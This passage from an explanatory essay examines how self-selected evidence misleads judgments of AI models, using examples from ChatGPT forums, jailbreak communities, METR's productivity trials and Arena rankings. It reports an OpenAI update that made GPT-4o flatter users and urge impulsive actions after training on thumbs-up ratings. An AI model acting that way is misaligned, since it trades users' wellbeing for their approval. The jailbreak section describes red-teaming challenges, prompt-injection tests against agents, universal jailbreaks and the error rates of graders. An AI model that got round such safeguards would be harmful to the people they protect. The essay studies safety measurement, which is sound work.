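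OpenAI gave better evidence of demand for GPT-4o on 29 January 2026, when it announced that it would retire the model for good and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users again protested loudly. Anyone who had treated the forum as a poll of ChatGPT's users would have greatly overestimated demand for the model.

The 0.1% figure needs careful interpretation, though, because most users could not choose GPT-4o. OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) noted. Mowshowitz put the share of people using ChatGPT for free at 98% in August 2025. If the 0.1% refers to all users and 98% of them were still using ChatGPT for free, about 5% of the people who could choose GPT-4o did so each day. If OpenAI counted only people with access,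 the share was 0.1%. In a service with 700 million users, 0.1% of all users would still be 700,000 people.

The figure also does not show that everyone else preferred the newer models. People seldom change a default setting. Only a small share of users had tried reasoning models before GPT-5, which suggests that few opened the menu even to get a stronger model. OpenAI had also made its newer models warmer since August in response to the protests, and some of GPT-4o's most devoted users may have cancelled their subscriptions. The share of users who wanted GPT-4o back in August 2025 was therefore probably higher than the share still using it in January.

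About a week after the launch of GPT-5, Altman told reporters that only "a very small percentage" of users had what he called parasocial relationships with a model, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. But users also had practical reasons for wanting GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledged that some subscribers needed time to move their creative work to another model, and one forum member said GPT-4o was better at such work. Forum posts can help identify losses like these even when they can't be used to estimate how many users were affected.

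Altman also told the reporters that OpenAI's API revenue had roughly doubled within 48 hours of the launch. That figure includes developers who never post on r/ChatGPT, but it is weak evidence that they were satisfied, because many were trying a new model for the first time. Developers also pay by the token, a fragment of text, and Latent Space pointed out that reasoning models can use more than ten times as many tokens to answer a question, so revenue can rise faster than the number of questions people ask.

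### An update that users liked too much

In April 2025, four months before GPT-5, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI had trusted users' approval over the doubts of its expert testers. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

During part of training, a model writes replies, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

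OpenAI's standard tests of the new version looked good. The company also gave it to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between replies and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not test for it. OpenAI released the new version because of the positive signals from users.

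OpenAI finished rolling out the ChatGPT update on 25 April. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that users posted many examples of the model's gushing praise on social media. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. The company called the launch "the wrong call", and Willison thought its biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and the live test over the experts.

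Self-selection explains only part of the error. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are volunteers, and they may differ from those who don't. But the live test could have misled OpenAI even if every user in it had rated every reply, because people rate a flattering answer while they are enjoying it, and any harm comes later, when they act on bad advice. Ratings from a larger or more representative sample would still have missed that harm.

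The expert testers were few and unlike ordinary users, yet they noticed something that did not show up in the numbers. Their job was to judge whether the model followed OpenAI's written guidelines, which discourage flattery.

### What early access is good for

One skilled tester is enough to find a fault, and finding it before release can spare millions of people. After the April failure, OpenAI promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to block a launch over testers' warnings even when the numbers looked good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who wanted to give feedback before some releases. Those volunteers will be more enthusiastic than most users. That does little harm if the aim is to find faults, but it makes them a poor guide to how many people will like the product.

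The choice of testers also determines which faults they are likely to find. All five people at the GPT-5 preview were developers, and their strongest praise was for its coding. Altman later said that OpenAI had expected almost everyone to welcome the upgrade and had not considered how attached some people were to the old models. A few devoted GPT-4o users could probably have warned the company quickly if it had given them early access to GPT-5 and told them that GPT-4o was about to disappear.

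Another reason to restrict access is that a model may be dangerous. Before releasing its most capable models, OpenAI checks whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or create a biological weapon, and has people inside and outside the company try to provoke unwanted behavior. Limiting a dangerous model to vetted testers means fewer people can misuse it while the company works on safeguards. But other researchers then can't check what the company and its chosen testers say about the model.

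### What an early reviewer should disclose

Some invitations have little to do with testing. In August 2026 OpenAI took a group of online creators to a luxury retreat in New York's Hudson Valley, with private cabins, beekeeping and farm-to-table dinners. One commentator estimated that it cost $10,000 a head (Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a 'comms disaster' instead*). OpenAI said the retreat gave creators hands-on experience with its new ChatGPT Work tools and that such collaborations were standard in the industry. One guest posted photographs with a caption about letting "my ai assistant do the work" while she enjoyed herself. A post like that is not evidence of how well the assistant works. Neither is the backlash to the trip, much of which was about the environmental and economic harm done by AI.

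Willison's short note on the GPT-5 preview helped readers far more, because it disclosed that he had been paid and had signed a waiver. Platformer's columns on AI open by disclosing that their author's boyfriend works at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Its report on the dinner with Altman added that the author, who could not easily pay for the meal, had donated $200 to a press-freedom group instead. Such disclosures help readers decide how far to trust a verdict, though they don't remove the bias. Readers also need details of the testing.

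| What the reviewer discloses | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Payment, travel, gifts, and ties to the company or its rivals | Whether the reviewer gains from a good or bad verdict |
| The terms of access, including any right of the company to see the review first | Whether the reviewer was free to publish criticism |
| The version, the reasoning setting, and whether it ran in ChatGPT or through the API | Whether the public will get the same model |
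| Who chose the tasks, and why | Whether the tasks favoured the new model, as a list of old failures does |
| The number of attempts, including the failures | The denominator behind the best examples |
| The dates and hours of use | Whether the verdict is a first impression |

Only the company can disclose how many people it gave early access to. If 50 people tried a model and five published rave reviews, those reviews are weaker evidence than they would be if only five had tried it.

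Reviewers could also save their prompts and the model's answers, run the same prompts on the public version after launch, and publish both sets. Answers vary between runs, so each prompt would need several tries. If Browne had published such a record, viewers could have checked whether GPT-5 had become worse or he had changed his mind about it.

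## What jailbreak forums show about AI safeguards

Early testers mostly try to get good work out of a model. Other volunteers try to make it misbehave, and their posts make up much of what the public sees of its safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce output those safeguards should block. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people began posting screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) describes how public examples of failures then appeared within hours of each new release from a big company. A few prolific users built collections that became a resource for the developers.

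### What people post and what they keep

A successful jailbreak is a failure of the company's safeguard. Someone who gets 39 refusals and one forbidden answer has one screenshot worth sharing. Refusals are dull to read and make the poster look unskilled, so the reporting ratio is far above 1, close to the extreme case in which people publish only safeguard failures. A thousand posts about successful jailbreaks could come from two thousand attempts or ten million.

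Forum members rarely check the screenshots that others post. A screenshot may leave out the earlier conversation, the model version and the number of attempts, and anyone can edit the text of a web page before capturing it. Posts also stay online after a company has fixed the weakness they describe, which makes the current model look worse than it is.

Forums also miss jailbreaks that people keep private. A company can block a jailbreak once it has seen it, so people who want theirs to keep working have a reason to hide it. In a 2023 study of jailbreaks from online communities, Shen and colleagues observed that these were increasingly moving from public platforms to private ones. Prize money is another reason not to post. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty of up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on a whole list of forbidden questions, and posting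 the method before claiming the bounty would put the prize at risk. A month with few new jailbreaks on a forum could mean that a safeguard is strong, that members are keeping what works to themselves, or that they have lost interest.

### Who takes part

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023. They started with the people who were most active in online discussions and demonstrations, then asked each to suggest others. The group included research scientists, a penetration tester, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Eight had PhDs, and 24 were men. The researchers had approached 12 people who were not men, but only four agreed to be interviewed.

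The researchers concluded that the activity was non-malicious and driven by curiosity and fun, along with some concern about harm. That may describe these 28 people well, but the way they were recruited made this finding likely. A person who wants a model's help with a crime has little reason to demonstrate jailbreaks in public or accept a recorded video call. Interviews like these can show the range of motives among prominent members, but not how common each motive is among everyone who tries to jailbreak a model.

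It helps to start with people who were not chosen for their interest in jailbreaks. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) began with 3,270 UK adults on the paid survey platform Prolific, selected in summer 2024 to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 used a chatbot at least once a week, and 906 remained after the main survey and its quality checks.

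Grosse and Ebert asked users whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, and then whether they had tried to make it answer anyway. Of the 906 users, 231 (25.5%) had tried, or about 28% of the 834 who answered the question about refusals. They gave three motives about equally often, and some named more than one: 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted a specific piece of information.

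About half of the people who tried to jailbreak a chatbot wanted something it had refused to tell them. They have no particular reason to join a forum afterwards, whereas people who jailbreak for fun may enjoy showing off the result. Forums therefore probably overrepresent hobbyists.

Women made up 42% of the weekly users but only 26% of those who had tried a jailbreak. About 16% of the women had tried one, compared with 32% of the men. Men's share was even higher among the 28 interviewees. However, that study was earlier and not limited to Britain, and eight of the twelve people it approached who were not men did not end up in the sample.

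The survey gives only a rough idea of how many ordinary users try to jailbreak a chatbot. It relied on people's memories, and its definition of a jailbreak was broad enough to include a respondent who said the chatbot had misread a request and that they were "doing nothing wrong". It also asked only about attempts, so it doesn't show how often users succeed.

### When a success is empty

A jailbroken model may agree enthusiastically to a request and then write something vague, wrong or incoherent. In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published claim that one jailbreak worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The paper making the claim had printed a shortened reply that seemed to contain dangerous instructions. When Souly and colleagues ran the jailbreak and read the full replies, they found them mostly vacuous or incoherent, with nothing a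 person could act on. A forum screenshot that shows only a reply's opening lines can mislead in the same way.

Their grading method, StrongREJECT, scores usefulness as well as compliance. A grading model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The method converts those ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and combines them:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

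A refusal scores zero. Any other reply is rated from 1 to 5 for being specific and for being convincing, and its score is the average of the two ratings after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reply rated 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing gets 0.25 and 0.5, which average to about 0.38. A grader that checked only for a refusal would count the same reply as a complete success.

To test the method, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies and took the median rating for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated the human scores by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overstated them by 0.01. The simple search also tended to rank jailbreaks higher when people found them less effective.

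The reason seems to be that many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. The researchers tried 37 of them on Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training, so that unwillingness to answer could not affect the results. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in ordinary models tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's marks on harmless exam questions. A forum that judges a jailbreak by whether the model stopped refusing will therefore overrate methods that produce poor answers.

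Safeguards can be weak even when most jailbreaks are empty successes. When Souly and colleagues took the highest-scoring jailbreak for each forbidden question, the average score was between 0.95 and 0.99 on all three safety-trained models they tested. Most methods were weak, but someone who could try all of them and recognise a good answer would nearly always have got one.

### One success in many tries

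Suppose that an attempt to get one particular forbidden answer works 1% of the time, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that 392 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 392 times, or about 0.02. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-0.01)^{392}\approx 0.98$$

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. For its own method, the study collected 392 replies to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one and counted the request as a success if that reply passed. The rival method got only one reply per request, so the gap between the two rates can't show which method is better.

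Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition alone by sending each of a set of unaltered requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta. For 83% of the requests, their grader counted at least one success. The best specialised method in a large published comparison had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point difference means little, but a method that uses 50 tries should at least beat 50 plain repetitions.

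The formula applies to a request with a 1% chance of success on every try, not to an average of 1% over many requests. If a model always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the other 99, its average is also 1%, but trying each request 392 times still gets answers to only 1% of them. Predicting the effect of repeated tries therefore requires knowing how the chance varies between requests. In experiments, Chouldechova and colleagues found settings with about the same success rate on a single try but very different rates over 49 tries.

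The members of a jailbreak forum together make a very large but unknown number of attempts. If 1,000 members each make ten attempts on a safeguard that fails once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one member will have a success to post. With ten times as many members, a success is almost certain. The number of posted successes can therefore grow with the membership even if the safeguard gets no weaker.

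Some reported successes also involve requests that a model had no good reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly forbidden requests from one category of a published test. They judged that answering one would clearly break the company's policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would be acceptable.

### Who decides what counts

Researchers with thousands of replies to grade usually give the job to another AI model. If the true success rate is *α*, and the grader recognises a share *t* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *u* of the rest, the reported rate will on average be

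$$t\alpha+u(1-\alpha)$$

Grading mistakes matter most when successful jailbreaks are rare. If the true success rate is 1%, a grader that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 5% of failed attempts as successes will report a rate of 5.9%. If the grader makes more mistakes on one company's model than on another's, two equally safe models will appear to differ.

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) shows how large these errors can be. Eight graders received the same 900 replies and the same instructions, but the share of replies they judged to comply with a harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On another 900 replies, one grader found no compliance, yet it agreed with the study's reference grader on 78% of them because plain refusals were common and easy to recognise. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that a grader can identify compliant replies.

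Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four graders with the majority view of three people on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of those it flagged was harmless, so it would have reported 17% too many successful jailbreaks. The other three graders, all small general-purpose chat models, caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies, and the worst would have reported 93% too few successful jailbreaks.

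Other studies also disagree about the direction of automated graders' errors, partly because of which replies people checked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human labels and found that four automated graders were on average only slightly more accurate than chance, and that part of the reported success of many attacks came from graders' false alarms. But people labelled only replies that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most of the easy refusals, so the near-chance accuracy applies to doubtful cases rather than to all replies. The study also could not count the harmful replies that the first grader had missed.

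In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), by contrast, the grader found 402 breaches in 618 replies, while a person who could not see its verdicts found 494. These replies were also mostly hard cases, since the grader had given conflicting judgments or none on 538 of them. Applying either study's error rate to an ordinary set of replies requires first correcting for how the researchers chose their cases.

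The person who posts a screenshot also judges whether the jailbreak worked, but has no written criteria and wants it to have worked.

### Challenges that log every attempt

Public challenges draw on the same kind of volunteers as forums, but the organisers also record failed attempts. The table shows three of these challenges. The second and third tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks for a user.

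| Challenge | Participants | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | 339 | More than 300,000 chats | 4 participants passed all eight levels |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | More than 62,000 (3.4%) |
| Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | 464 | 271,588 chats | 8,648 (3.2%) |

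Anthropic invited the public to get past a new safeguard on one of its Claude models and obtain detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that worked on every question. On a forum, those four would have posted their results, and there would have been almost no record of the rest of the 3,700 hours.

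The log also shows that a run of failed jailbreak attempts can prove little. In an earlier invitation-only test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. If the two systems were equally strong and people found such a jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, there would still be a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. This calculation assumes a steady rate, which is doubtful because participants learned as they went and Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day.

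Denominators also need checking. Anthropic reports 339 participants, but its chart shows the same number of people passing the first question. This suggests that people who tried and never got that far were left out. If so, the share of people who passed all eight levels was lower than 4 in 339. Anthropic was able to use its records to check its automated grader, and found that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different result if graded again. Nobody can run this check on a forum, because the failed attempts no longer exist.

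In the challenge that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants saw an agent's reply before deciding whether to submit the chat for judging, and they submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 chats. The success rate depends heavily on the denominator, since the 8,648 successes are 12.8% of the submissions but 3.2% of all chats. Nobody judged the other chats, so 3.2% is the minimum success rate across all chats. The two percentages differ because participants chose what to submit, and forum members make a similar choice before they post.

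The organisers also hid the names of the 13 models and shuffled their order for each participant, so that people could not all target a model with a bad reputation. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% between models. These rates are better for comparing the models than any forum data, but a few skilled participants still had a large influence on them. Participants could also see more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker normally would. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use.

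Even a complete log describes only people who signed up to attack a model, often for money, under rules that the organiser set. Researchers can avoid some of this bias by attacking the models themselves, with the same effort for each. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports such a test, which measured the cost of reliably breaking four models' safeguards. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, though a greater effort might break them.

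### What one verified success settles

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company had to disable them for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details, but that the company believed the reason was a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and said it exposed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

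Anthropic was one side of the dispute and had an obvious interest in playing the demonstration down. But this kind of objection is worth raising, because a genuine bypass can still give an attacker nothing new. The demonstration also did not refute Anthropic's main claims, which were that its safeguards were much more effective than earlier ones and that thousands of hours of testing had turned up no universal jailbreak. The company had not claimed that nobody could get past the safeguards, and it suspected that no model could yet resist every jailbreak.

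If Anthropic had made that stronger claim, one verified success would have refuted it, however many failed attempts went unrecorded. Verifying a success requires someone else to repeat it on a known version of the model, and a person who understands the subject to read the whole answer. No number of posts, verified or not, can show how often ordinary users get past a safeguard. Measuring that would require a random sample of their conversations, including the many in which nobody tried.

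## Developers who would not work without AI in METR's trial

Enthusiasts can also bias evidence by withholding it. In August 2025 METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, began a randomised trial of AI coding tools. Some of the developers who valued AI most refused to take part, and others held back the work they expected AI to help with most. This probably made the tools look less useful than they were.

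### The first trial

METR had run a similar trial from February to June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for five years on average.

Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

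Earlier studies had counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, which can rise with AI even if developers get no more done. Becker and colleagues instead compared the time that developers reported spending on tasks they had defined before the coin flip:

$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}}-1$$

*S* is negative when tasks took less time with AI and positive when they took more. The result was +19%, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

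The 19% figure is now dated. It describes developers using early-2025 tools on code they knew extremely well, and fewer than half of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that it didn't show AI to be useless in other settings or predict how later models would perform. The gap between how fast the work felt and how fast it was matters more today, because many current claims about AI and productivity rest on what users say.

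### The follow-up

By the time of the second trial, many developers had started using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole job from a written request. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that many more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI.

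Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and METR recruited 47 more from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks. As in the first trial, they listed each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or disallow AI.

According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of the developers said they were leaving some tasks off their lists because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

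METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. If a task took longer without AI, a developer who values an hour at $100 would gain $50 from each extra hour at the old rate but lose $50 at the new one. METR thinks the refusals and missing tasks were mainly due to higher expectations of AI, but that the lower pay probably contributed. The pay fell while the tools were improving, so the trial can't separate the two causes.

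| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group's result alone shows that AI saved time. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The change since early 2025 is harder to attribute to chance, because the intervals for the original 16 developers and the ten who returned overlap only in the range from 2% to 9% more time. But the later figure doesn't include six of the original developers.

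The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) pointed out that some people shared the follow-up online as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure came from the ten returning developers, and METR considered the data too unreliable to measure the effect. METR believes AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, partly because of its conversations with participants, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup.

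### What random assignment protects

Random assignment makes the tasks done with AI comparable to those done without it, but both groups may still differ from the tasks that developers never submitted. For example, a hypothetical developer might have 100 tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and withhold half of them.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
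| 50 submitted | 100 | 95 | 5% less |
| 50 withheld | 100 | 50 | 50% less |
| All 100 | 200 | 145 | 27.5% less |

The coin flip assigns about 25 of the submitted tasks to each condition. Tasks average 1.9 hours with AI and 2 hours without, so the trial measures a 5% reduction in time. That figure is correct for the submitted tasks, but the reduction across all of the developer's work is 27.5%.

METR thought the problem affected only a minority of tasks, so assuming the developer withheld half is probably too pessimistic. If the developer withheld a fifth of the tasks and the savings stayed the same, the reduction across all the work would be 14%, still nearly three times the trial's figure.

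The error grows when developers refuse to take part. Suppose another developer with the same amount of work stays out of the trial, and AI halves the time they need for all of it. AI then reduces the total time for both developers' work by about 39%, while the trial still shows 5%.

Developers who liked AI coding tools had to work without them on half of their tasks to take part in METR's trial, while FSD fans could supply evidence by using the product and filming it.

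### Tasks abandoned after the coin flip

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. This undermines the comparison because the two groups of finished tasks are no longer alike.

Suppose that half of all tasks take one hour without AI and half take three, and that AI saves 5% on each. If developers finish every task when they can use AI but abandon half of the three-hour tasks when they can't, the finished tasks average 114 minutes with AI and 100 minutes without it. AI then appears to make tasks take 14% longer, when it actually shortens them by 5%. METR's calculation adjusts for how long developers expected each task to take, which should remove much of this error to the extent that their expectations were accurate.

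Task times were also hard to measure. Developers often turned to something unrelated while an agent worked, and some found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Counting the wait as working time makes AI look slower than it was. Others said they wrote different amounts of documentation or tests with AI than without it, so the times being compared did not always cover the same amount of work. METR judged all of these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

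### Do developers know where AI helps?

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true time savings. This assumes developers could predict which tasks AI would speed up most. If they couldn't, the tasks they withheld would resemble the ones they submitted, and leaving them out would have little effect on the estimates. The first trial gives some reason to doubt developers' predictions, since its participants were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time.

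The blogger TFD (2026) tested this with METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI reduced task time by about 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. Developers therefore seem able to predict, to some extent, where AI will save more time, which supports METR's view of the direction of the bias. The evidence is thin, though, because TFD gave no uncertainty intervals and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference.

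TFD also roughly adjusted for the missing work by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that they resembled the cases in the data where AI helped most. This gave a time reduction of about 20%, which TFD did not offer as a best guess. Half may be too high a share of missing tasks, because METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks. But the assumed gains may be too small, since a task that takes 2 hours instead of 20 is a 90% reduction, far more than the 25% that TFD estimated for the developer who gained most. Without assumptions about the missing tasks, the data give only very wide worst-case bounds.

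### Why developers' own estimates cannot fill the gap

Asking the developers who stayed out how much time AI saves them may not produce reliable answers, though some report enormous gains. In the first trial, developers' estimates were off by about 39 percentage points, even though they had just done the work both with and without AI.

From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and heavier users of AI reported larger gains, so the survey may have overrepresented the kind of enthusiasts the trial lost. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect.

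METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

The error from the first trial can't reliably correct such answers, partly because it can be applied in more than one way. Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time. Subtracting 39 percentage points from that reduction leaves 28%. But the developers in the first trial took about 1.5 times as long as they thought, and multiplying the time by 1.5 gives a reduction of 50%. There is no good reason to prefer either figure, or to assume that 16 people's misjudgment of older tools applies to everyone using newer ones.

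Respondents may also do different work now that AI has made some tasks faster. Someone who builds an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of ten does that task ten times faster, but adds no extra value if the dashboard is worth no more to the project than an hour of ordinary work. METR therefore also asked about the value of people's work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI, well below the threefold gain in speed.

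### METR's other methods

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the trial's method "now unreliable". In February, METR had listed several alternatives. It could run shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, so that developers would accept working without AI for a while. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, which would leave them less room to choose tasks. But even more developers might refuse to take part if they risked losing AI completely. Such a trial would also be less precise, because it would compare different developers, whose speeds vary, rather than the same developers with and without AI.

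Records of everyday work avoid the refusals because nobody has to work without AI. Amy Deng of METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven colleagues produced in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and Deng divided this estimate by the time the colleagues spent. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

Selection has the opposite effect here, because transcripts include only the tasks that people chose to give to AI. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at the usual speed for the rest gets 2.5 times as much done, but the transcripts show a factor of four. Deng treated the ratios as a soft upper bound. Several colleagues also estimated their own gains, and all their estimates were below Deng's ratios, which is another reason not to assume that people's estimates are always too high by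 a fixed amount.

The truth need not lie between the trial's result and the transcripts' ratios. The transcripts came from seven METR employees, who are not a sample of open-source developers. The AI model's time estimates were also often wrong by a factor of two or three, and Deng had only 34 human estimates to check them against.

METR has also used evidence from AI companies. In its *Notes* in July 2026, Thomas Kwa discussed Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. He concluded that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher achieves. This estimated gain is much smaller than the increase in code, which illustrates why the first trial did not count code.

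In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much faster the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarised the estimate as about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. This measures the progress of a whole company, not the time a developer saves on a task. Readers can't check how METR reached its estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

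On 30 November 2026, METR published *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot of a different kind of trial. All participants had eight hours of active work to make the same script for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

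Participants in the pilot could not withhold the tasks that suited AI best, and nobody had to work without it. But the pilot covers only one task, which may suit Fable 5 unusually well or badly. It also compares two AI models, so it can't show how much time either saves over working without AI. Multiplying the 1.8 by Opus 4.6's speed-up over working without AI would show this for the task, but measuring that speed-up would require persuading enough developers to do the task without AI.

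## Weighting volunteers to represent all users

METR struggled to find developers for its trial, but Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a website where anyone can compare language models, has plenty of volunteers. Researchers at UC Berkeley launched the site in 2023. Volunteers had cast more than 82 million votes by June 2026, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*. AI companies often cite the site's rankings when they announce a new model. The rankings reflect the preferences of AI users in general only if the voters resemble other users, or if someone can correct for the differences.

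The usual correction is weighting. A pollster whose sample has too few old people counts each old person's answer more heavily. Weighting has worked well in some surveys and failed badly in others, including some of the largest.

### How votes become scores

A visitor to Arena types a request, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or say both are bad, and then learns which models wrote them. The site picks the models, so a fan can't simply choose a favourite and vote for it.

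Counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method also common in sports rankings, as Singh, Nan and colleagues explained in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Each model has a score *s*, and among voters who pick a winner, the chance that model A beats model B is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(s_B-s_A)/400}}$$

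A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. Two models with equal scores should each win half the time, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If model A beats model B in 60% of votes, A's score is about 70 points higher. If B also beats model C in 60%, A should be about 141 points above C and win 69% of votes between them, even if voters have never compared the two directly.

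Gaps at the top are much smaller. In the third week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon had 1520, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A 7-point lead means winning 51% of the time. Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1488 points, should still beat the leader in 44% of votes. With margins this thin, a modest change in who votes could reorder the list.

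### Who votes on Arena

In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's founders wrote that they expected their users to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers" keen to try the latest models. The French government runs a similar site, and its organisers report in *compar:IA* (2026) that their users also lean towards people already interested in AI. They add that visitors with no real task may type short, artificial requests to test a model.

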